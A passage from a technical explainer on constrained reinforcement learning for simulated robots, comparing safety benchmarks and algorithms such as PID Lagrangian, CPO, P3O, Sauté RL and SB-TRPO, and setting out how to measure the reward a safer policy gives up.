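In Lift, meeting the constraint can also leave an agent with almost no reward. At Level 3, the Spider has to keep four of its six feet off the floor. Every agent that met the cost limit scored 0.1 points or less, compared with 15.6 for the unconstrained agent. As usual in continuous tasks, we can't tell from the scores whether the robot can't walk that way or the algorithms failed to learn how.

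### Limits that don't bind

At the other extreme, a limit may have no effect. In the Height task in *CRAX*, the humanoid moves forwards under an imaginary low ceiling, and its cost rises when its centre of mass is too high. At Level 1, where the maximum is 1.30 metres, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 20.2, below the limit of 25, although its training did not discourage standing tall. It also met the limit in the first two levels of Pathway, with costs of 15.0 and 21.8. In total, it met the limit in three of the 24 combinations of task and level.

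PPO's policy already satisfies the limit in these tasks, so if a constrained agent earns less than PPO, the limit can't be the reason. The difference comes from the algorithm. For example, violations early in training may have led it to a policy that remained too conservative.

Reward and safety can conflict in Height Level 1, since an unconstrained agent trained with SAC exceeded the limit. Whether a limit binds should depend on the best unconstrained policy, which PPO may not have found. A designer can reduce this risk by training unconstrained agents with more than one algorithm before choosing the limit d. The benchmark's developers also tried a limit of 15, which would bind for PPO in this task.

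### Benchmarks with other aims

Several benchmarks change the robot or what it can sense. Bullet-Safety-Gym (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 environments and runs on PyBullet, a free physics engine. GUARD (2023) extends Safety Gym's approach to more kinds of robot, including arms and a drone. Safe-control-gym (2022) lets researchers disturb a robot's controls or change its physical properties to test whether a policy stays safe when the robot doesn't behave as expected.

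Tristan Tomilin and colleagues built *HASARD* (2025) on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter *Doom*, so the agent has to recognise danger in images instead of receiving labelled distances. Learning from images can make a task too hard to measure the trade-off between safety and reward. In *CRAX*, even unconstrained PPO failed to learn a useful policy in five of the eight tasks when agents received camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

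*CRAX* is designed mainly for speed. It runs the simulation on a graphics processor and, at its peak, completes 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, so researchers can repeat each experiment more often. However, it loses some physical detail because the simulator doesn't yet support certain kinds of collision.

### What the simulated cost leaves out

The contact formulas don't include force. A robot that nudges a vase and one that smashes into it have the same cost for that step, and the second may have the lower total if it bounces off sooner. A violation also has no consequences. After driving through a hazard, the Point robot is undamaged and keeps earning reward, whereas a real robot might need repairs or be switched off.

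The simulator also identifies every violation correctly, and its lidar readings distinguish between types of object. A physical robot has to infer both violations and object types from imperfect sensors. Policies that are safe in the simulator could fail for this reason alone, and Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to complex real applications.

The largest omission from these tasks is people. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully included the safety considerations that matter when humans and AI systems work together. The closest thing to a pedestrian is the gremlin, an object that moves along a set pattern. The robot incurs a cost only when it touches a gremlin, so passing one at full speed with a millimetre to spare incurs no cost.

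## Training a policy to stay within its cost limit

For a small grid, a linear programme gives the best policy at any cost limit. Nobody can write that programme for a simulated robot, so a training algorithm has to change the policy a little at a time and measure the cost of each new version. Algorithms differ mainly in what they do when the cost is too high.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach trains the agent on reward minus λ times cost, and keeps adjusting λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. It uses two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel keep the critics separate in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on the combined score would be out of date after every change.

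Each critic gives an advantage, which is how much more reward or cost an action leads to than the policy's average in that state. The algorithm combines the two:

A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. With λ = 1, the combined advantage is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so the update makes the shortcut more likely. With λ = 2, it is (3 − 4)/3 ≈ −0.33, so the update makes the shortcut less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large λ from causing huge changes to the policy.

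After each batch of episodes, the algorithm also updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

J_C is the average cost per episode in the batch, and K is a learning rate.

### Five updates by hand

In this example, the cost limit is 25, the current cost is 45, λ = 1 and K = 0.02. For simplicity, we assume that each policy update changes the cost by 50 × (1 − λ), so the cost rises when λ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. In the first update, λ rises by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to 1.4, and the cost falls by 20.

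| Update | λ, ordinary rule | Cost | λ, with proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 45 | 1.0 | 45 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 25 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 45 | 1.0 | 25 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost reaches the limit after one update, but λ is still 1.4, so the cost falls further, to 5. λ then drops too low, and the cost climbs back to 45. A sixth update returns λ to 1.0 and the cycle starts again. The cost averages exactly 25 over the cycle, so a smoothed plot would show it at the limit. Yet a third of the policies exceed the limit by 80 percent, and another third give up reward for safety that the limit doesn't require.

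Real training is noisier and has longer cycles, but Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

### The PID correction

The ordinary rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add the other two parts of a standard PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

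Δ is the present excess cost, J_C − d. I is the running sum of Δ and can't fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are the weights on these terms.

The last two columns of the table use K_P = K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0. When the cost drops to 5, the proportional term turns negative at once and λ falls to 0.6. The cost is back at 25 after the second update and stays there. The cost settles this neatly only because of the numbers chosen, but the proportional term also removed most of the oscillation on a task where the Doggo robot has to reach goals with a cost limit of 50. It kept returns high on that task over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term also removed overshoot in a noisy task.

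Raising K_I alone can also reduce the oscillation, but it lowers reward. In a button-pressing task, a K_I of 0.1 controlled the cost, but λ swung between extremes, so the agent kept switching between learning the task and avoiding cost. Its final return was lower than with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term.

The right settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, λ must also be ten times larger, and it takes much longer to reach that value with the old settings. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

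The Lagrangian method with a proportional term is a sensible default if the limit is on average cost and some violations during training are acceptable. It is a poor choice for a limit of zero, because cost can't be negative, so J_C − d can't be negative and the running sum I never falls. The proportional term lets λ drop when the cost does, but the part of λ that comes from early violations stays for the rest of training.

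### Trust-region methods

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. *TRC* (2023) sets out the problem that CPO solves at each update. In the notation used here, it is

maximise E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) A_r(s, a)] over new policies π′

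subject to J_C(π) + E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and KL(π, π′) ≤ δ

The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted cost, which is calculated from data collected with the old policy. Suppose the old policy has a discounted cost of 24, the limit is 25, and γ is 0.99. If a candidate's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.02, its predicted cost is 24 + 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 26, and CPO rejects it. The prediction is reliable only when the two policies are similar, so the last constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ.

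*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the method, proves a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. The practical algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, so its updates can still exceed the limit. When that happens, it takes recovery steps that reduce cost and ignore reward. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), recovery is often difficult in practice.

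That paper's own method, FOCOPS, solves almost the same problem with simpler calculations. It first works out the ideal new policy without asking whether the neural network can represent it. *CSPO* (2026) gives the solution for a policy that is already within the limit, which in the notation used here is

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp[(A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ]

where τ controls how far the policy moves. Suppose a short cut and a detour are equally likely. The short cut has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the detour has −1 and −2. With τ = 1 and λ = 0, the short cut's probability rises to 88 percent, and with λ = 1 it falls to 12 percent. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as it can.

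CPO suits a designer who has a safe starting policy and wants every policy the robot tries during training to stay within the cost limit. It takes more computation per update, and Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in the original Safety Gym comparison. FOCOPS is easier to run but still has a λ to adjust.

### Charging only for the excess

P3O, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) presented in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, uses a penalty that applies only above the limit:

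maximise E[R] − κ max(0, E[C] − d)

In the four-route example with d = 0.5, the best route under an ordinary penalty of 2 is LEDGE, which leaves most of the budget unused. If the penalty of 2 applies only to the excess, LEDGE scores 15.9 and HAZARD scores 16, but the mixture of the two that uses the whole budget scores highest, at 16.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite penalty κ on the excess is enough, and in this example any κ above 1.16 works.

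P3O's penalty weight κ grows steadily during training up to a fixed maximum. If the maximum is too low, the final policy still exceeds the cost limit, and if κ grows too fast, the agent may become cautious before it has learned the task. P3O therefore suits a designer who can roughly estimate from earlier runs how much reward the agent must give up to stay safe.

### Alternating between reward and cost

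*CRPO* (2020) takes a step that increases reward if the measured cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces cost otherwise. When there are several limits, it reduces the cost for one that the policy currently violates. CRPO has no multiplier to tune and works with any standard policy update, so it is quick to try on a new task.

Each step optimizes either reward or cost and ignores the other. Suppose each reward step raises the cost by 4 and each cost step lowers it by 2. Near the limit, two thirds of the steps then undo the cost increases from the other third. Wagner and colleagues argue that where violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, this kind of method works almost entirely on reducing cost and the agent performs its task badly.

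### Showing the agent its remaining budget

All the methods above limit average cost. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep every episode within its budget. It adds the running budget described earlier to the agent's observations. Once the agent exceeds the budget, it gets a fixed penalty at each step instead of its usual reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent, because the constraint is now part of the environment.

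The researchers tested this on a double pendulum that the agent has to balance, with a budget of 40. The Lagrangian and CPO agents met the limit on average by being careful from some starting positions and careless from others. The Sauté agent had the best overall results. When the researchers hid the remaining budget from it, it became too cautious and left part of the budget unused, which hurt its performance.

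The budget is only a starting value, so it can change after training. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 also worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

Sauté RL suits tasks with a real budget per episode, such as a maximum dose. On Safety Gym navigation, a few episodes went over budget and a few others earned very little reward because the agent prioritized safety. The penalty also needs tuning. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but some went over again at values of 10,000 and above, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and it has no remaining budget to track if the limit is zero.

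### Aiming for zero violations

When the cost limit is zero, CPO can fail to learn the best policy. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that works like a door to a room. Entering the room earns the reward, but one of the two actions available inside does harm. The best policy always enters and always picks the harmless action. Until the agent learns to avoid the harmful action, it violates the limit, so CPO takes recovery steps. These reduce cost as quickly as possible, partly by making the agent enter less often. They never make entering more likely, so an agent that starts out entering half the time can never earn more than half the available reward.

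Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of it, normally 75 percent. The rest of the update can go towards reward. Suppose the best step for cost would lower the cost by 2 and the best step for reward would raise the cost by 1. The update has to lower the cost by 1.5, so SB-TRPO mixes five parts of the cost step with one part of the reward step. With β = 1, the method becomes CPO. For environments with finitely many states, the researchers prove that the exact version of the update reaches the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, the highest return available at that cost.

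They trained each method five times for 20 million steps on difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of zero.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| | CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| | CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
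| Hopper speed limit | SB-TRPO | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% |
| | CPO | 880 | 0 | 100% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 890 | 2.9 | 58% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and its return was nearly eight times as high. On Hopper, it had no advantage over CPO. On Point Goal, CPO's negative return means the robot on balance moved away from its goals, but SB-TRPO still had a violation in about one in three episodes, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use. The rival algorithms ran with a software library's default settings, and tuning them better for a zero limit might have narrowed the gap.

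### Violations that shorten the future

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the running total of cost with a probability of survival. A violation of size c leaves the agent with a survival probability of

α = exp(−kc)

where k sets how severe violations are. The algorithm multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by α. With k = 0.9, a violation of size 1 leaves 41 percent of the present reward and of everything the agent could earn afterwards. The episode itself continues, so the agent can still learn from what happens next. Because losing future rewards benefits an agent whose rewards are negative, the researchers add 0.1 to every reward during training on Safety-Gymnasium.

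They built the idea into two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, and tested both on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. After a million steps on the Ant speed-limit task, AS-SAC had a return of 2779 and a cost of 0.4, compared with 1522 and 20 for CPO. This comparison favours AS-SAC because it is off-policy and can reuse old experience, whereas CPO needs fresh data for each update. With ten million steps, the best algorithm in a standard library reached a return of 3297 on the same task within the cost limit.

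The method failed on CarButton, where VT-MPO's cost was 303 and AS-SAC's was 311. It does not track the total cost, and the survival probability is a poor substitute once violations are common. With k = 0.9, ten violations reduce survival to about 0.01 percent, so the score hardly distinguishes an episode with ten violations from one with 300. On PointGoal, AS-SAC was over the limit after a million steps, with a cost of 57.6. After three million steps, its cost was 23.3 and its return was 18.1.

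Survival is a more natural standard when each violation shows that something is going wrong now, as in the researchers' main application, simulated human walking. They limited speed, joint torque, the force of each footfall and the number of active muscles, and rewarded low effort. On a body with 90 muscles, VT-MPO's best gait was within the normal human range for 62.9 percent of the walking cycle. EWA, a rival method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort, reached 64.6 percent. VT-MPO achieved its best result after 21 million training steps and EWA after 90 million, but the researchers warn against treating this as a measure of learning speed.

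### Allowing for small changes to the policy

An update based on limited data may produce a policy that becomes unsafe if the network's parameters change slightly. To account for this, each update in *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) starts by finding a small change that would make the current policy worse, judged by reward and cost together. The algorithm then calculates the direction of improvement from that worse policy and applies it to the original one.

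This makes the agent quicker to abandon a rare action that proves unsafe and slower to adopt a rare action that proves safe. Mani and colleagues derive the effect for a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve. By their formula, with the settings they plot, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the average gets an update about 30 percent larger than usual, while an equally rare safe action gets one about 24 percent smaller.

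SHAPO was added to four existing methods: CPO, CRPO, Sauté RL and a Lagrangian method with PID control. Each was tested on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10 and two MuJoCo walking tasks in which each fall counted as a violation, with five training runs each. SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every case. On PointGoal, for example, Sauté RL already had the lowest cost per step during training, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the return. SHAPO also lowered the cost of the worst episodes, although in Walker2d the 5 percent of episodes with the highest cost still typically ended in a fall.

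The researchers kept the original methods' settings and tuned two new ones for SHAPO, which gave it some advantage. Each SHAPO update also needs a second gradient calculation. The main tests measured cost and return during training, so they are better evidence that SHAPO reduces accidents while an agent learns than that the finished policy stays safe when its parameters change.

### Guiding an off-policy agent back to safety

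In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) attribute the oscillation of Lagrangian methods to two causes. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls and the reward pulls the policy back over it. The reward critic may also be unreliable inside the safe region because it was trained on little data from there, a problem that can be worse for off-policy methods. Their algorithm adds a second pull towards safety that doesn't weaken when the cost falls.

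For each stored state, SGPC takes the action the policy would choose and tries 15 small random changes to it, or 63 in navigation tasks. It uses the cost critic to find a nearby action with a lower predicted violation, and the update adds a pull towards that action. If the original action already looks safe, the pull is zero. The weight on this pull, μ, rises whenever SGPC finds a safer action and never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region again. SGPC affects only training and doesn't replace the robot's actions as a shield would.

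The table compares SGPC with PID control of λ, both built on SAC with a cost limit of 25. The researchers tested five trained agents per method for 100 episodes each.

| Task | SAC-PID return | SAC-PID cost | SAC-SGPC return | SAC-SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d speed limit | 1608 | 17.1 | 2831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid speed limit | 5697 | 8.9 | 6006 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal | 26.2 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
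| CarGoal | 34.8 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton | 33.2 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

On the walking tasks, SGPC was safer and earned more reward. Its advantage on Walker2d grew with a limit of 5, where it had a return of 2601 and a cost of 0.08, compared with 839 and 12.8 for SAC-PID. On CarGoal and PointButton, it lost about a tenth of the return and used around half of the permitted cost. It may have stayed so far below the limit because μ can't fall. SGPC is therefore a good choice when staying under the limit matters more than using all of it, but a weaker one when the limit already includes a safety margin.

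### What to check when training goes wrong

Before changing an algorithm, the designer should plot the return, the cost and λ during training. The following patterns have different causes.

- The cost is far below the limit and the return is low. λ probably rose while the agent was still having many accidents, and it hasn't come down. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a limit of 25, λ can fall by at most 0.025 per update, so it needs at least 400 updates to get from 10 to zero. Put a maximum on λ first. For CPO, which has no λ of this kind, count the recovery steps. If they make up most of training, try SB-TRPO with β below 1.

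- The cost swings above and below the limit. λ is reacting too late, as in the worked example. Add a proportional term before raising the learning rate, because a high learning rate can reduce the return.

- λ keeps growing. Either no policy can meet the limit, or the algorithm is comparing two different quantities, such as an undiscounted cost with a discounted limit. Check the units, then train an agent to minimise cost alone. If even that agent exceeds the limit, change the limit or the task. Letting λ grow doesn't help. At λ = 99, the reward has only 1 percent of the weight in the combined advantage.

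- The agent is safe but stands still. It has probably learned that moving is dangerous before learning that moving pays. In a test by Milosevic and colleagues with a fixed penalty strength of 0.1 on CarButton, AS-SAC ended with a return of zero and a cost of zero. Start with a weak penalty and strengthen it gradually, provided that early accidents are harmless. This isn't a certain cure. With a gradual increase to 0.9, the CarButton agent had a cost of 311 and still earned almost nothing.

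- The average cost is within the limit, but a few episodes are very bad. The algorithm is doing what the constraint asks, so more training won't help. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 17.1 for a Lagrangian agent on Hopper, under the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 34.1. Some episodes must have exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Those figures pool five trained agents, so first look at each agent separately, in case one of them caused all the violations. If every agent has bad episodes, replace the limit on the average with a budget for each episode, as in Sauté RL, or with a limit on CVaR.

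## Measuring how much reward a safer policy gives up

An agent can meet its cost limit by doing very little, so a low cost alone doesn't make a policy good. Researchers therefore compare its return with that of an unconstrained agent trained on the same task:

reward loss = (R_u − R_s) / R_u

The reward loss of a safer policy is (R_u − R_s)/R_u, where R_u is the unconstrained agent's return and R_s is the safer policy's return. In the easiest version of the Goal task in *CRAX*, an ordinary PPO agent earned 36.6 points with a cost of 100.4 per episode. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 34.3 points with a cost of 24.9, just under the limit of 25. Its reward loss is therefore 2.3/36.6, or 6 percent.

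The percentage of reward lost depends on what an agent gets for doing nothing. At Level 3 of the Height task, the unconstrained humanoid earned 3868 points and the best agent within the limit earned 2753, a loss of 29 percent. But the reward includes 1 point per step regardless of speed, or 1000 points in a full episode. If both agents lasted the whole episode, the safer one lost 39 percent of the reward for actually moving. The percentage is also uninformative when the unconstrained return is close to zero, and meaningless when it is negative. Reporting the loss in task units, such as goals reached, also helps. In one recorded episode of the Goal task, the unconstrained robot reached 33 goals and a robot trained with CRPO reached 31.

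### A protocol

A fair measurement takes six steps:

1. Train the unconstrained agent with as many steps, runs and trial settings as the constrained agents get.
2. Train each constrained agent at several cost limits. Include one limit so loose that the unconstrained agent already meets it. Any reward loss there comes from the algorithm.
3. Test the finished policies on layouts that did not occur in training, and record return and cost separately, without discounting.
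4. Discard every policy whose average cost is over the limit.
5. Compare the return of the remaining policies with the unconstrained return, and state the uncertainty of both.
6. Report the cost during training as well.

When policies that exceed the cost limit are discarded, a small difference in cost can change the measured loss of reward. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS earned 37.2 points, more than the unconstrained agent, but its cost of 25.1 was slightly over the limit. A strict rule excludes it and leaves a loss of 6 percent, while a tolerance of half a unit would admit it and leave no loss. The designer should therefore fix the tolerance before seeing the results.

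Each trained policy should be checked against the cost limit separately, because a designer will deploy one policy, not an average of several. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained simulated racing cars on a Safety-Gymnasium track with barricades, where each step of contact costs 1 and the limit is 25. Five runs of their main method had an average cost of 22.5, within the limit, and an average return of 31.8. However, the run with the highest return had a cost of 32.6, and without it the average return falls to 26.7. Results should also report the share of discarded runs, since otherwise an algorithm that produces one safe policy in ten attempts would look better than it is.

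A test meant to use new layouts can reuse training layouts without anyone noticing. Tetteh and Fleming found that the driving simulator MetaDrive picks a scenario by taking the random seed modulo the number of scenarios, which is 100 by default. Their test seeds, 10,000 to 10,019, therefore loaded scenarios 0 to 19, which the agents had trained on, and all methods looked equally unsafe. The researchers raised the number of scenarios to 10,000. By their formula, the test seeds still load scenarios 0 to 19, but an agent with 10,000 training scenarios will rarely, if ever, have met any one of them.

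### Counting violations during training

Safety Gym measures the final policy's return and cost, as well as the average cost per step over all of training. A cost limit of 25 per 1000-step episode corresponds to 0.025 per step.

An average over training lets cautious periods cancel out reckless ones. The oscillating agent from the worked example of the Lagrangian method, whose cost went through 45, 25, 5, 5, 25 and 45, would seem to have kept to its limit of 25. *CRAX* therefore adds a measure called cumulative violation, which counts only the excess:

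V = (1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, with t running from T₀ to T₁

C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps of training, d is the limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. For the oscillating agent, two policies in six exceed the limit of 25 by 20 each, so V is (20 + 20)/(6 × 25), or about 0.27. This means the agent's excess cost averaged about 27 percent of the limit over training.

A designer can also record the longest run of consecutive violations. For the oscillating agent, the longest run is two policies. Within an episode, the same measure distinguishes 25 separate touches of a hazard from a single stay of 25 steps, even though both have the same total cost.

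On Level 1 tasks, *CRAX* compared the cumulative violation of four methods with how quickly they learned. Learning speed was the area under the reward curve, scaled so that a method scores close to 1 if it reaches the best final return early. P3O had the highest average speed score, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the version with PID control. But P3O also had the largest cumulative violation on every task except Circle, and on the humanoid speed task its average excess was larger than the budget itself. On every task where either Lagrangian method had violations, the PID version had fewer. The two had similar final scores, so comparing only the finished policies would not have shown this advantage.

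All four methods met the limit on the humanoid speed task by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS also hardly learned to run. Its final return was 228, compared with 2443 for PPO-Lagrangian. An agent that never learns a task has few opportunities to violate its constraint, so violations during training should be read together with return.

### Reward losses in CRAX

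*CRAX* tested an unconstrained PPO agent and seven methods that take cost into account, with ten training runs each. It publishes only averages over those runs, so the table can exclude whole methods but not single policies. The table gives the reward loss, relative to PPO, of the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost under 25. A negative loss means that this method got more reward than PPO. Of the eight tasks, earlier comparisons left out only Reach, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target past flat hazards.

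| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6% | −144% | −118% |
| Push | under 1% | 26% | 18% |
| Circle | 10% | 31% | 55% |
| Reach | 14% | 8% | 39% |
| Velocity (humanoid) | 55% | 70% | 65% |
| Height (humanoid) | PPO within limit | 35% | 29% |
| Lift (six-legged Spider) | 1% | 20% | 99% |
| Pathway (Walker) | PPO within limit | PPO within limit | 61% |

In Circle and Lift, the loss of reward grows as the constraint tightens at each level. It rises from 10 to 55 percent in Circle as the permitted area shrinks, and from 1 to 99 percent in Lift as the Spider has to keep two, three and then four feet off the floor. On the humanoid speed task at Level 1, PPO earned 5376 points and PPO-Lagrangian 2443, a loss of 55 percent. This is close to what one would expect, since the speed limit was set at half of an earlier PPO agent's maximum.

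These figures are optimistic because they use the best of seven methods, chosen after the results were known. No method was best everywhere. P3O had the highest safe return in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level but met the limit in only 17. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 23 but had the highest safe return in only two. On Push at Level 1, the loss is under 1 percent with FOCOPS and 59 percent with PPO-Lagrangian. The task and the limit are the same in both cases, so the limit doesn't account for most of PPO-Lagrangian's loss there.

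### When the safer agent earns more

On Goal at Level 2, FOCOPS earned 73.3 points at a cost of 24.6, while PPO, the unconstrained agent, earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. PPO was free to follow the same policy as FOCOPS, which earned more than twice as much, but didn't find it. Knowing the cost can't fully explain the gap, since PPO-Lagrangian also received the cost and earned only 16.7. An agent trained with Sauté RL earned 61.3 at a cost five times the limit, so a high return didn't depend on being safe either.

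The unconstrained agent is thus a trained policy with its own flaws, so its reward is not an upper bound. Some of these flaws can be detected without comparing it to a better agent. The levels of the humanoid speed task differ mainly in the speed limit, which an unconstrained agent ignores, so PPO should earn about the same at every level. It earned 5376, 5966 and 2583 at Levels 1, 2 and 3. The best safe agent earned 903 at Level 3, which is 65 percent less than PPO earned at that level but 85 percent less than PPO earned at Level 2. In Circle, PPO earned between 127.0 and 127.5 at all three levels, so the losses measured there are more trustworthy.

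Human demonstrations can also show that an agent has missed reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded a person steering Safety-Gymnasium robots by keyboard. On a task where a car has to push an object to a goal, the person earned 7.5 points at zero cost. An unconstrained SAC agent earned 1.5 at a cost of 245, so the person's reward loss relative to SAC would be about −400 percent.

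Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, report a case where it is easier to see why a safer policy can earn more reward. In Armament Burden, an agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone, and it incurs a cost when it carries too much. Overloading also slows the agent, which can reduce its reward. At Level 2, unconstrained PPO earned 4.2 points, while PPO with a fixed penalty for cost earned 7.6 with about a sixteenth of the cost. The agent apparently learned something about the task from the penalty that it had not yet learned from the reward alone.

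Some tasks have a maximum return that doesn't depend on any trained agent, which can help expose mistakes in reported results. In Precipice Plunge, another HASARD task, the agent earns points for each unit of depth it descends in a cave, and several agents reached about 243 points at Level 1, apparently the bottom. Tomilin and colleagues also tested different weights for the fixed penalty, and report returns of 610 for a weight of 0.1 and 442 for a weight of 0.5, far more than an agent could earn by reaching the bottom. If the calculation subtracted only part of the cost during training and then added all of it back, correcting for this brings both returns to 242. This is probably a bookkeeping error, and return should be recorded before any penalty is subtracted to avoid it.

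### How much of the loss comes from poor training

Settings unrelated to safety can change the measured loss of reward more than the constraint does. PPO's clip setting, ε, limits how much a single update can gain by changing an action's probability. With ε = 0.3, changing the probability by more than 30 percent brings no further gain. *CRAX* used 0.3 in its main experiments and tried lower values with three runs each. On Push at Level 1, lowering ε to 0.1 had the following effect.

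| Method | Return, ε = 0.3 | Return, ε = 0.1 | Cost, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID control | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

In the main experiments, unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 on this task. The lower setting therefore turns a large apparent loss into a gain of about a quarter, with the same task, limit and safety method. On Goal at Level 1, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian from 33.9 to 37.2 and eliminated its 6 percent loss. But the benchmark's developers did not try the lower setting on unconstrained PPO, which might have improved just as much. The measured loss shrinks when the safe agent is tuned better and grows when the unconstrained agent is, so tuning only one of them can greatly distort the comparison.

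The reward lost because of the algorithm, rather than the limit, is easiest to see where PPO already meets the limit. On Height at Level 1, PPO earned 5230 points within the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian earned 47 percent less and CRPO 65 percent less. On Pathway at Level 1, FOCOPS earned 89 percent less than PPO, while P3O earned 11 percent more. The base algorithm also matters. In a separate comparison on Height, a Lagrangian method built on SAC earned 4988 points, while the one built on PPO earned 2719.

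Two experiments by Tomilin and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. In one, they gave PPO-Lagrangian the game's full set of controls instead of a simplified set. The agent's return in the cave fell from 147 to 41, even though more controls should make it possible to do each task better. In the other, they split a PID-controlled agent's training evenly across three levels of difficulty instead of training it only on the hardest. This raised its return at the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, from 6.7 to 18.8. The agent used slightly more of its cost budget, but the limit and the number of training steps were the same.

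*CRAX* found that training on easier levels first helped most methods on Reach and improved results on Pathway and Height, but did not help on Goal. Starting from an unconstrained policy and then adding the constraint helped only on Pathway, where agents trained directly at the hardest level had become too cautious and left part of their budget unused. On Reach, most agents that started this way ended up over the limit.

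### Tightening and loosening the limit

A single limit gives one point on the reward–cost frontier, and a sweep over several limits roughly shows its shape. *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted their cost to each limit, and tighter limits reduced the return on every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. A concave frontier, such as the one a linear programme gives for a grid world, would produce this pattern, although trained policies don't have to follow it.

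As on the exact frontier, the slope between two limits shows how much reward the policy gives up in that range for each unsafe step avoided per episode. A designer can more easily judge whether avoiding one more unsafe step is worth that much reward than whether a 12 percent reward loss is acceptable on its own.

Tomilin and colleagues also found that stricter limits lowered PPO-Lagrangian's return, though in some tasks the return did not change in proportion to the limit. They then tried a limit of zero, in versions of the tasks where a violation ends the episode or destroys most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned practically nothing on five of the six tasks. On Remedy Rush, for example, its return fell from 36.4 at the normal limit to 0.01. On the sixth, set in a cave, it learned to climb down without ever being hurt and earned 194 points, compared with 147 under a limit that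 allowed some injuries. The agent with the looser limit could have climbed down the same way, but it didn't learn to do so in training.

The racing study is a reason to be cautious about sweeps in which nothing seems to change. Tetteh and Fleming trained a Lagrangian agent on the track with barricades at three different limits.

| Limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
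| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |

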